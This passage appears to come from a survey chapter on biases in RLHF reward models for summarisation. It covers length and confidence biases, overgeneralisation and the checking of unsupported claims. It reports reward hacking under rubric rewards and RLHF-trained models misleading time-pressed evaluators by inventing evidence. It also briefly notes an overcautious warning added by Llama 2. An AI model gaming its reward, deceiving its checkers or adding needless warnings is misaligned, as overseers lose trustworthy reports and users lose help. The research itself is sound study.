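In another test, the researchers had reward models score a post's title and the same title written twice, which adds tokens but no information. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the single title higher 85% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only 58% of the time. The policy that Stiennon and colleagues over-optimised most wrote long, poor summaries that still gave the rough gist of the post.

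### How a small reward per token outweighs accuracy

Suppose a reward model adds 0.05 points for every token, on top of whatever it gives for accuracy. Summary A is accurate and has 28 tokens. Summary B has 44 tokens and includes a claim that the post does not support. If the two were equally long, labellers would choose A 65% of the time, which in the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to a lead of $\log(0.65/0.35)$, or 0.62 points. B's 16 extra tokens earn it 0.80 points, so

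$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(0.62 - 0.05 \times 16) = \sigma(-0.18) \approx 0.45$$

The reward model now gives the inaccurate summary a higher score. Any summary more than 12 tokens longer than A could make the same error and still score higher than A.

These numbers are invented, but they show why the problem is hard to spot. One extra token raises a summary's predicted chance of winning from 50% to 51.2%, and the longer summary is the better one in many pairs anyway, so the length bias barely lowers accuracy on held-out comparisons. Optimisation then amplifies the bias. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, and a supervised model equally likely to write either summary, the best possible policy would write B 37 times as often as A, whereas without the reward for length it would write A about 240,000 times as often as B.

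The TL;DR task limits how much reward a policy can gain from length. The length term can add at most 1.2 points between a 24-token summary and a 48-token one. Answers to open questions can grow by hundreds of tokens, and the best-known study of length bias is based on tasks of that kind.

### What preference tuning gains from length alone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences, none of them about summaries. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to questions. Stack contains technical questions from the StackExchange sites, with answers ranked by users' upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both replies, one of them after being told, for example, to be unhelpful.

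PPO made the outputs longer in all three. To measure the reward gained at constant length, the researchers sorted outputs by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket, they subtracted the starting model's average reward from the trained policy's. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more outputs.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
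| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain at constant length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of 8 samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, PPO raised the reward by 0.82 points overall, but by only 0.02 points among answers of similar length. This 2% share is uncertain because few answers after PPO were short enough to fall in the same length bucket as the starting model's. In a second run, a stronger KL penalty kept answers to 120 tokens on average, and only 15% of the gain remained among answers of similar length. Length mattered less on Stack, perhaps because the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length.

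In the WebGPT figures, 130 extra tokens came with an extra 0.80 points, or roughly 0.006 points per token. At that rate, 100 extra tokens cancel the lead of an answer that would otherwise win 65% of comparisons.

Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model and trained the policy with

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $L$ is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. This reward ignores the question and everything the answer says. Judges built from OpenAI's language models still preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for PPO with the learned reward model. On the other two tasks the length-only policy was one point ahead.

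The judges did not simply choose the longer text. On WebGPT, taking the longest of eight samples from the starting model produced answers averaging 141 tokens, which won only 48% of the time, while the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty made the difference, because it forced the policy to lengthen its answers with text the starting model was likely to produce, such as added description, rather than with repetition. Without the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and won 53%.

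So training for length can improve a weak model's answers. But the result still reflects poorly on the reward model, which had learned from nearly 20,000 human comparisons. On WebGPT, its policy's win rate was only two points higher than the length-only policy's, and its answers were almost twice as long.

One WebGPT question was why adults don't roll out of bed. The starting model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the model gave a seven-sentence answer. It added discomfort, fear of falling, a decision to lie still and various medical conditions, and concluded that staying in bed was mostly due to choice and comfort.

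DPO lengthened outputs as well, to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD.

### Which comparisons teach the bias

The longer output is preferred in only 56% of the WebGPT pairs, 60% of the Stack pairs and 63% of the RLCD pairs. Yet when Singhal and colleagues scored eight outputs for the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

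A reward model's scores can correlate strongly with length even if it rewards length only slightly. If a model learned nothing from WebGPT except that longer answers win 56% of the time, it would score the longer answer only about 0.23 points higher, but its scores would follow length almost perfectly. The high correlation mostly shows how little else the actual model had learned. It was 61.5% accurate on held-out WebGPT pairs, about 6 percentage points better than always picking the longer answer.

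An obvious remedy is to balance the data, so the researchers discarded comparisons until the longer output won as often as it lost at every difference in length. On WebGPT this removed the correlation between length and reward, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD accuracy fell from 80% to 73%, and the correlation hardly changed, ending at 0.62. Balancing worked only on Stack. The reward model there became less accurate, but the policy trained against it wrote 148-token answers, shorter than the starting model's, and the judges preferred them to answers from ordinary PPO 57% of the time.

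To see why balancing can fail, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes over the data and recorded how much higher the model scored the preferred output in each pair. For most pairs, this margin stayed near zero throughout, so the model never learned them. Among the rest, the larger the margin, the more often the preferred output was the longer one. In the pairs that the model got confidently wrong, the preferred output was overwhelmingly the shorter one.

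Much of what a reward model learns therefore seems to come from a small group of easy pairs. The reasons behind the other choices, such as a factual error or a missed point, probably differ from pair to pair, so a reward model needs many examples to learn any one of them, whereas length works the same way in every pair. Removing the easy pairs did not eliminate the length bias. Reward models trained only on pairs with small leads were less accurate on all three tasks, and on WebGPT the correlation with length was still 0.67.

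The direction of the bias depends on what the labellers were asked to judge. When the researchers trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO did not lengthen the outputs. Short refusals are usually harmless, which may explain the negative correlation. Labels for helpfulness or coverage bias the reward model towards longer outputs.

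### Newer reward models

Reward models have improved since 2023, but their scores still correlate with length. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a standard Bradley-Terry reward model on 80,000 general preference pairs, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Its scores on RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, had a correlation of 0.533 with length.

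The preferred texts in the training data averaged 623 tokens including the prompt, against 707 for the rejected ones. Li and colleagues conclude that a reward model can learn to favour length even when its data show no preference for it. The averages can't establish this, because the longer answer could still have won most comparisons if a few rejected answers were extremely long. The correlation between length and score also includes any cases where the longer answer deserved its higher score.

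A more direct measure is a reward model's accuracy when the better answer is the shorter one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports this for three public models on RewardBench, another test set. It also gives results for the easy part of RM-Bench, where the better answer has the more elaborate style, and the hard part, where it has the plainer one. Style there includes formatting as well as length, and none of the tasks is summarisation.

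| Reward model | RewardBench, better answer longer | RewardBench, better answer shorter | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 89.9% | 89.3% | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX, 7 billion | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| INF, 70 billion | 96.7% | 95.7% | 92.8% | 52.4% |

On RewardBench, only FsfairX looks badly biased. INF, which led that benchmark in December 2025, loses just one point when the better answer is shorter. On RM-Bench, all three lose about 40 points when style and quality conflict, which leaves them close to chance. The benchmarks most likely differ because the pairs in RewardBench differ clearly in quality, so style rarely affects which answer scores higher.

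One of the paper's examples compares two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. The shorter answer correctly explains that trees stop making chlorophyll and other pigments become visible. The longer one, which has bold type and several paragraphs, invents an "autumn hormone". FsfairX scored the false answer slightly higher than the correct one (−3.031 against −3.047), so anyone using the model to label preference data would record it as the preferred answer.

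Shinoda and colleagues used the three reward models to label answers to 60,000 prompts, then trained two language models on the labels with DPO. Answers became longer in every case, though some of the extra length may have been useful. INF had almost no length bias on RewardBench, but training on its labels still lengthened answers by 12% for one language model and 27% for the other.

### Length under rubric rewards

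Some developers now replace the single learned score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model called a verifier checks which criteria an output meets. If all the criteria describe desirable things, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier decides that the output meets it and 0 if not. No human comparisons go into this score, so it can't inherit a labeller's liking for length, but it can reward length in another way. Suppose an answer meets six of ten equally weighted criteria, and the policy adds five sentences. One of them meets a seventh criterion, one is false and three are irrelevant. The reward rises from 0.6 to 0.7, because the false and irrelevant sentences cost nothing unless some criterion mentions accuracy or brevity.

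In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found this pattern on medical and scientific questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on rubrics whose weights were all positive. Their stronger verifier agreed with a panel of three leading language models on 92% of criteria. After they trained the model against this verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges assessing overall quality without a rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less factually correct, less concise and less relevant.

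Most of the gains came on criteria that an answer meets by including something. Higher scores on these criteria were correlated with longer answers that contained more claims, and with lower ratings from the judges who had no rubric. This correlation does not prove that the added length caused the lower ratings. A more accurate verifier would not solve the problem, because the rubric gives no credit for leaving things out. A checklist of key points for a summary would have the same flaw, since it measures only coverage.

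Verifiers' mistakes can also favour longer summaries. Mahmoud and colleagues examined more than 53,000 cases in which the verifier gave credit and all three panel models gave none. In 21% of these, the verifier accepted text on roughly the right topic in place of the specific claim the criterion required. A policy can earn such credit by mentioning more topics.

### Judges of summaries have the bias too

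Evaluating a finished summariser won't reveal the reward model's bias towards length if the judge shares that bias. Human labellers preferred the longer news summary 62% of the time, as the earlier table shows, but nobody knows how much of that preference was due to better content.

Language models that judge summaries can have a stronger preference for length than people do. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two TL;DR summaries was better, it chose longer and more repetitive ones than people did. They therefore also asked it which summary was more concise, and used that prompt for their main results.

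Outside summarisation, the evidence on automatic judges is mixed. Singhal and colleagues found that picking the longest of eight samples brought a clear gain on one of three tasks. Shinoda and colleagues found a larger effect when GPT-4 Turbo judged general answers. A policy trained on GRM's labels won 47% of comparisons, while one trained on labels from the same reward model with a length penalty won 40% with answers 28% shorter. After a statistical correction for length, the order reversed, with 38% for the first policy and 44% for the second. The rubric experiments, in which judges rejected more complete answers, also show that a language model doesn't always choose the fuller answer.

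### Is length only a sign of informativeness?

A natural defence of reward models is that they favour length because longer outputs contain more information, and much of the evidence fits this. Labellers usually improved summaries by adding to them, preference tuning improved coverage most, and even training with a reward based only on length produced better answers than the starting model gave.

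Added information can't fully explain why reward models prefer longer summaries. The larger TL;DR reward model often rewarded repeating the title, which adds no information, and FsfairX gave the higher score to an answer whose extra material was false.

Comparison data alone may not be enough to determine how much of the preference for longer summaries is justified. Suppose that every summary labellers saw used ten tokens for each point it made. A reward model that gives 0.5 per point and one that gives 0.05 per token would score all these summaries identically, so we could not tell which is right from any amount of such data. If a policy then added 20 tokens of padding, the second model would raise the summary's score by 1, while the first would leave it unchanged.

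Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that underspecification can make a feature unrelated to quality indistinguishable from one that matters. They call a feature spurious if expected quality does not depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features are held fixed. The definition applies to a particular set of outputs. Among short human-written summaries, length can be a reasonable guide to content. But once a policy has learned that tokens earn reward, it may add tokens that carry no content, and length is then no longer a reliable guide to content in the summaries it writes.

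Labellers could separate the two explanations by comparing summaries where extra length doesn't mean extra content, such as a tight summary and a padded one that makes the same points. A length penalty takes less work, but it doesn't teach the reward model to distinguish content from padding. When Lamparth and colleagues tried one on general prompts, answers became shorter, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

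## Why reward models prefer confident wording

Checking a summary takes much longer than reading it, because the labeller has to find the source passage behind each claim. When the source is long, few labellers will do this for every claim, but they notice at once which of two summaries sounds more confident. People who sound confident often do know more, so tone is a reasonable clue for a labeller who is short of time. The label records which summary the labeller preferred but not why. A reward model trained on many such labels can therefore learn to give lower scores to summaries that hedge, which means using wording that marks uncertainty or limits a claim, such as "may" or "in this sample".

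Suppose a source reports a finding with a hedge. One summary keeps the hedge and another drops it. A share $c$ of the labellers check the source, and they all choose the first summary. The others choose the confident one with probability $t$. The confident summary's share of the votes is then

$$P = (1-c)\,t$$

If $t$ is 0.8 and 30% of labellers check, the unfaithful summary gets 56% of the votes, and it keeps its majority as long as fewer than 37.5% check. A reward model that fitted these votes exactly would score it 0.24 points higher, and optimisation would increase that gap, as in the wedding-dress example. These numbers are invented, but experiments support each step of the argument.

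### Annotators miss errors in assertive text

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some outputs, they gave the models a hidden instruction to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the outputs, and the researchers then marked 300 of them themselves to estimate the true error rates.

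| Hidden instruction | Unfaithful, per crowdworkers | Unfaithful, per researchers | Factually wrong, per crowdworkers | Factually wrong, per researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported more than half as many factual errors as the researchers did in the cautious outputs, but less than a tenth as many in the authoritative ones. The researchers' rates are rough because they knew what they were testing and because the subset covered five kinds of instruction, so each rate comes from about 60 outputs at most. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three outputs, much smaller than the gap between crowdworkers and researchers. The results pool all three tasks, so they don't show how strong the effect is for summaries alone.

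In an earlier part of the study, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 outputs, while another gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and unfaithfulness lowered it much less. A single preference label therefore carries little information about faithfulness.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and overall quality. This doesn't prove that tone raised the scores, because good answers may also sound more assertive. But the crowdworkers clearly had trouble rating each quality separately. They marked responses as factually wrong more often when the responses had been written for a different prompt, although swapping the prompt can't make a statement false.

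### Reward models mark hedges down

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a public reward model whose training data included the TL;DR comparisons. They used it to score openings to answers about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03 points, emphatic ones such as "I'm 100% certain" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86. In the Bradley-Terry model, a plain opening with the average score would beat an average hedged one 99.7% of the time.

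The labels in the reward model's training data also favour confident wording, but only slightly. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, so a text with a hedge lost about 53% of the time. That rate corresponds to the other text scoring 0.12 points higher, compared with 5.89 in the test. The reward model seems to have amplified a small tendency in its training data, much as reward models do with length. However, the test used half-finished answers about capitals, which are unlike most of that data.

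Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts. Labellers favoured plain statements, which readers take as confident, so a summariser can sound certain without adding any words. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer. People relied on plain and emphatic openings about 90% of the time, and chose to look the answer up for about 90% of the hedged ones.

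The penalty on hedges is partly justified. In one study, nine language models answered multiple-choice questions, and 53% of their emphatic answers were right, compared with only 32% of their hedged ones. A reward model with no information about the subject would therefore score answers more accurately by marking down the hedged ones. The penalty becomes a problem when a policy learns to leave out the hedge and still gives the same wrong answer.

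Reward models can also favour confidence when it is stated as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of an answer and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad.

To correct this, Leng and colleagues trained a reward model further on answers with high and low scores attached. The new loss was

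$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,h)-r(y_c,l)\big)+\log\sigma\big(r(y_r,l)-r(y_r,h)\big)\big]$$

where $h$ and $l$ are high and low confidence scores. It teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on the answer labellers chose and low confidence on the one they rejected. On a set of school mathematics problems, a policy trained against the corrected reward model had a calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) 6.4 percentage points lower than after ordinary PPO, and was slightly more accurate. The method assumes that the rejected answer deserves less confidence. For summaries that is shaky, because labellers sometimes reject the more accurate one, as four of seven did with the wedding dress.

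### The penalty in current reward models

Later reward models still penalise hedges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. They compared answers that began "The answer is" with the same answers preceded by a statement of doubt. A reward model that can tell correct answers from wrong ones should score a plain correct answer highest, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one lowest.

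The table's first column of figures gives the average drop in how often the reward model scored the correct answer above a wrong one when the correct answer included a hedge. The next two columns show how often it scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with one column for questions where it could pick out the correct answer and one for questions where it could not.

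| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (percentage points) | Favours plain version, reward model knows the answer | Favours plain version, reward model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 64.1% | 48.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 30.6 | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 23.1 | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 22.6 | 95.8% | 82.3% |
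| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 27.1 | 99.7% | 98.6% |

DeBERTa is the model Zhou and colleagues had tested. Hedging lowers the newer models' accuracy more, partly because DeBERTa barely beats chance on many of these questions and has little accuracy to lose. More seriously, the last two columns show that the Skywork models score the plain version higher almost every time, even on questions they can't answer correctly. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama, which led a standard leaderboard for reward models at the time of the study, scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 46% of the time.

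The bias varies between reward models. On a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, AllenAI-Llama favoured the plain version 85% of the time when it could pick out the correct answer and 24% when it could not, which is roughly the desired behaviour. When the researchers labelled answers with "low", "medium" or "high" confidence, Skywork-Llama's preferred label had a correlation of 0.35 with whether it could pick out the correct answer, the highest of the five models.

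Fein and colleagues could remove most of the penalty without retraining. They averaged each reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, and used the difference as a direction $p$ that represents hedging. They then subtracted that component from each activation $h$ before the model computed its score:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

After the correction, the drop in accuracy caused by a hedge shrank to less than 2 points for every model, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama now favoured the version without a hedge 65% of the time when it could identify the correct answer and 34% when it couldn't. So the model already contained the information it needed to judge hedges sensibly. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy using the corrected scores.

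There is less evidence about language models that act as judges. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit in which Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote answers without changing their length, then scored them with the reward model Skywork-Llama and a leading language model acting as judge. Of the 17 features they tested, 10 raised the reward model's score but lowered the judge's. These included an invented quotation from a named official and made-up supporting details. The judge evidently gave less credit to text that merely sounds well informed. The audit did not test hedges.

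### Approval without correctness

A biased reward model may still train a harmless policy, so the behaviour of trained policies matters more. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to choose between two answers to a question and argue for its choice. The questions were about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The reward came from one of two models, the first fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and the second to general chatbot preferences.

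They then hired 35 evaluators and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Most adults would need about 15 minutes to read a passage that long, so the evaluators were in much the same position as a labeller with a long source and two summaries.

| | Specific reward model, before training | After | General reward model, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
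| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% | 58.5% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% | 65.1% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Approval of the model's answers rose by 6.0 percentage points with the specific reward model and 9.4 with the general one, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained against the specific reward model. The second row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the extra acceptances.

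Besides changing their tone, the trained models selected or invented supporting evidence and built consistent arguments with subtle errors of reasoning. Wen and colleagues also found that in a programming task, approval rose but correctness did not, even though the reward came from passing two simple tests and no learned reward model was involved. This suggests that the underlying problem is weak checking. A stricter time limit presumably makes it worse, but the study did not measure how evaluators would have done with unlimited time.

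In one case, training against a reward model that strongly penalises hedges did not make the policy sound more confident. Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-Llama, the reward model that lost 27 points when a hedge was added. The policy's average stated confidence on trivia questions was 0.81 before training and 0.80 after, and its calibration did not get worse. Stated confidence rose only in the runs with a length penalty. However, the training was short, and the developer had already tuned the starting model.

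Preference tuning can also teach caution. Meta tuned Llama 2 on a large amount of human preference data. When Hosking and colleagues asked it for a sloe gin recipe, its response included a warning that making sloe gin might be illegal and a suggestion to buy it instead. Another company's model gave a recipe. Labellers judging harmlessness reward a kind of caution that those judging helpfulness may not.

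### What happens when a summary drops a hedge

None of these tests of reward models was designed for summaries. In an answer to a trivia question, "I'm not sure, but" expresses the writer's own doubt, whereas a hedge in a summary usually comes from the source. If a paper concludes that a drug may help, a summary that omits the "may" makes a different claim. A reward model that penalises hedges expressing the writer's doubt might not penalise those taken from the source, but the two kinds use many of the same words.

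An invented example shows how a hedged finding can turn into a general claim in small steps.

| Version | Words | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| In an eight-week trial of 84 adults with mild hypertension, the drug lowered blood pressure slightly. | 16 | The source's finding |
| The drug lowered blood pressure in adults with mild hypertension. | 10 | The size and length of the trial and the size of the effect are gone |
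| The drug lowers blood pressure in people with hypertension. | 9 | The result of one trial has become a general rule, for more people |
| The drug treats hypertension. | 4 | A small change in a measurement has become a treatment |

Each version is shorter and sounds more confident than the one before, although none contains an emphatic phrase. The second leaves a lot out but remains faithful. The third is unfaithful because results from 84 adults with mild hypertension can't show what the drug does for everyone with the condition.

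A support checker, an automatic model that estimates whether a source supports a claim, should accept the second version and reject the last two. It might well accept the third, though, because that version describes the same drug, outcome and direction of effect as the second, and differs only in a verb's tense and the people it covers. Nothing in the source contradicts it. The general claim could even be true, in which case the summary would be factual but still unfaithful to the source. To catch the error, a checker would have to treat scope as part of the claim.

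### Overgeneralisation in summaries of science

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the original scientific texts and recorded whether each summary's conclusions were broader. A typical overgeneralisation replaced the past-tense finding that a treatment was effective in a study with the present-tense claim that it is effective. Most of the models overgeneralised, and DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

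The odds that a model's summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times the odds for a human-written summary of the same kind of material (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. If 10% of human summaries overgeneralised, this ratio would imply that 35% of model summaries did, and if 30% of human summaries did, it would imply about 68%.

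Models told to avoid inaccuracies were about twice as likely to overgeneralise as models asked only to summarise. Perhaps asking for accuracy leads models to write more authoritatively, but this is a guess. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages describe models of that time.

### Why the models overgeneralise

The study compared finished models, so it can't separate the effects of preference tuning, pretraining and brevity.

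The experiments on hedges make preference tuning a plausible cause. Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-3 and Llama 2 models at different stages of training. When answering questions, the base models used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the preference-tuned versions used more emphatic phrases. But those models are old, and nobody has shown that preference tuning makes a summariser drop the hedges in its source.

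Pretraining alone could teach a model to overgeneralise. Language models learn to write about science partly from press releases and news reports, which often present the findings of a small study as a general rule. If this is the main cause, a model trained without preference labels should overgeneralise too.

Brevity also favours confident wording, because a writer short of space will probably cut hedges before the finding itself. Length bias partly protects hedges by slightly rewarding the extra words, but four of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested no longer do this. On school mathematics problems, those four picked the correct solution over a wrong one less often when the correct solution was long-winded, so they penalise both long answers and hedged ones. But brevity can't easily explain the whole gap between models and people, because human summaries are short as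 well.

A fairly simple experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could take one model before and after preference tuning, have both versions summarise the same hedged findings at several fixed lengths, and count the hedges each summary keeps. If tuning causes the loss, the tuned version should drop more hedges at every length. If brevity causes it, both versions should drop more as the limit tightens. If both overgeneralise even when the limit is generous, pretraining is the more likely cause.

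### When plain wording is right

A summariser that hedged everything would be unfaithful too. If a source says that a court dismissed an appeal, a summary saying that the court may have dismissed it misreports the source. A reward model should penalise that hedge, just as it should score a plain correct answer above a needlessly hedged one when a labeller prefers the plain answer.

Needless hedges can also lead readers to make worse decisions. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran, players decided in each of 50 rounds whether to rely on an AI assistant's answer. In the first 20 rounds, the assistant hedged five correct answers for one group and sounded sure of five wrong answers for another. The first group made the right decision 66% of the time in the early rounds, compared with 76% for the second. Once the assistant's wording matched its accuracy, the first group rose to 98% and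 the second to 86%. The second group also began to rely on hedged answers more often, even though every hedged answer in their game was wrong.

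## How unsupported claims in a summary are detected

*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduces a small support checker, gives an example of an unsupported claim that is easy to miss. In an interview, Lin says that some airlines will blame weather and labour problems, which they consider outside their control. Trippler first replies that both are within the airlines' control, then accepts the excuse about weather and objects only to the one about labour. According to the summary, some airlines consider both problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The source doesn't support that claim about the weather, because Trippler accepts the airlines' excuse.

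The detection methods below all check a summary against its source, but they compare different pieces of the two texts and so tend to miss different errors.

### Human annotation

Developers test automatic methods of detecting unsupported claims against human labels. For *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), 11 annotators, most of them specialists in this kind of error, read ten language models' summaries of 75 short passages, 750 summaries in all. They highlighted and labelled each suspect piece of text and noted their reasons, using a tool that showed the most similar sentences in the passage.

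An "unwanted" error either contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither in the passage nor true. A "benign" one adds something that is missing from the passage but true or reasonable. The annotators used "questionable" where people might disagree about whether there was an error.

The researchers measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They used each annotator's most severe label for a summary. After the annotators had discussed their disagreements, alpha was 0.749 for telling error-free summaries from those with unwanted errors, and 0.679 with benign errors as a third category. It was 0.582 when the researchers instead grouped benign errors with error-free summaries and used "questionable" as the third category. While the annotators were still working alone, alpha was sometimes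 as low as 0.

Other schemes sort errors by what went wrong. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses seven types from FRANK, an older collection of annotated news summaries. A summary can name the wrong person or thing, misstate what happened, get the time or place wrong, use a pronoun that refers to the wrong person, connect two events wrongly, or be too ungrammatical to convey the right meaning. The seventh type covers information from outside the source. Agreement among FRANK's annotators was 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure. None of the seven types quite fits the airline summary, which extends a real disagreement to a topic it didn't cover.

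Annotators also overlook errors, and datasets differ in how they combine votes. SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries, counts a summary as faithful only if all three experts gave it full marks for consistency. QAGS-C, a smaller set, takes a majority vote on each sentence. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked both sets, and two of the researchers reviewed cases where the models and the original label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. The reviewers read the models' explanations first, which may have swayed them, but some of the original labels were probably wrong.

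### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier takes two texts, called the premise and the hypothesis, and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To check a summary, researchers use the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) recounts that Falke and colleagues first tried this in 2019 and found that classifiers trained on standard entailment data did poorly.

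One reason is that the standard data mostly pair short texts, while a source can run to many paragraphs. SummaC, a method from 2022, therefore compares individual sentences. A simple way to combine the results is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i P(d_i \text{ entails } s_j)$$

where $d_i$ are the source's sentences and $s_j$ the summary's $n$ sentences. Each summary sentence gets the score of its best match in the source, and the summary gets the average.

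A classifier that reads one source sentence at a time fails when the evidence is spread over several sentences, because it can't combine them. For example, Trippler's first sentence appears to support the claim that experts disagree about the weather, but the next sentence removes that support.

### Question answering

Question-based methods such as QAGS and FEQA generate questions from the summary, answer each one from both the summary and the source, and give a higher score when more of the answers match.

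The method might miss the error in the airline summary if it never generates a question about whether experts reject the weather excuse. A question about who disagrees with the airlines would get matching answers from both texts. The method can also fail by answering a question wrongly or by treating two wordings of the same answer as different.

Both of these older approaches worked well on older summaries. On FRANK, Song and colleagues found a correlation with human judgements of 0.84 for the question-based QAFactEval, 0.83 for a version of SummaC and 0.83 for their own method using GPT-4. FRANK's summaries come from systems built in 2021 or earlier, whose mistakes may have been easier to spot than those of later models.

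### Checking one claim at a time

A claim-level method splits the summary into short claims, checks each against the whole source and reports the share of them that the source supports. *MiniCheck* splits the airline summary into four claims.

| Claim | What the interview contains | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Some airlines say weather is beyond their control | Lin reports this | Yes |
| Some airlines say labour problems are beyond their control | Lin reports this | Yes |
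| Experts disagree about the weather | Trippler accepts the weather excuse | No |
| Experts disagree about labour problems | Trippler rejects the labour excuse | Yes |

The summary scores 75%. A method that counted error-free sentences would give it zero, because its only sentence contains an error. A strict annotator might also object to the plural "experts" if Trippler is the only expert in the interview.

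Splitting a summary into separate claims can introduce errors. A claim that begins with "he" or "this" may mean nothing without the sentence before it, and a qualification can get lost when it ends up in a separate claim. Each extra claim also requires another check.

The evidence on whether splitting sentences into separate claims improves accuracy is mixed. *MiniCheck* reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims and the share of unsupported claims that a checker classifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%. Splitting sentences into two to four claims each barely changed GPT-4's score, from 75.3% to 75.6%, and lowered the best MiniCheck model's score from 74.7% to 73.3%.

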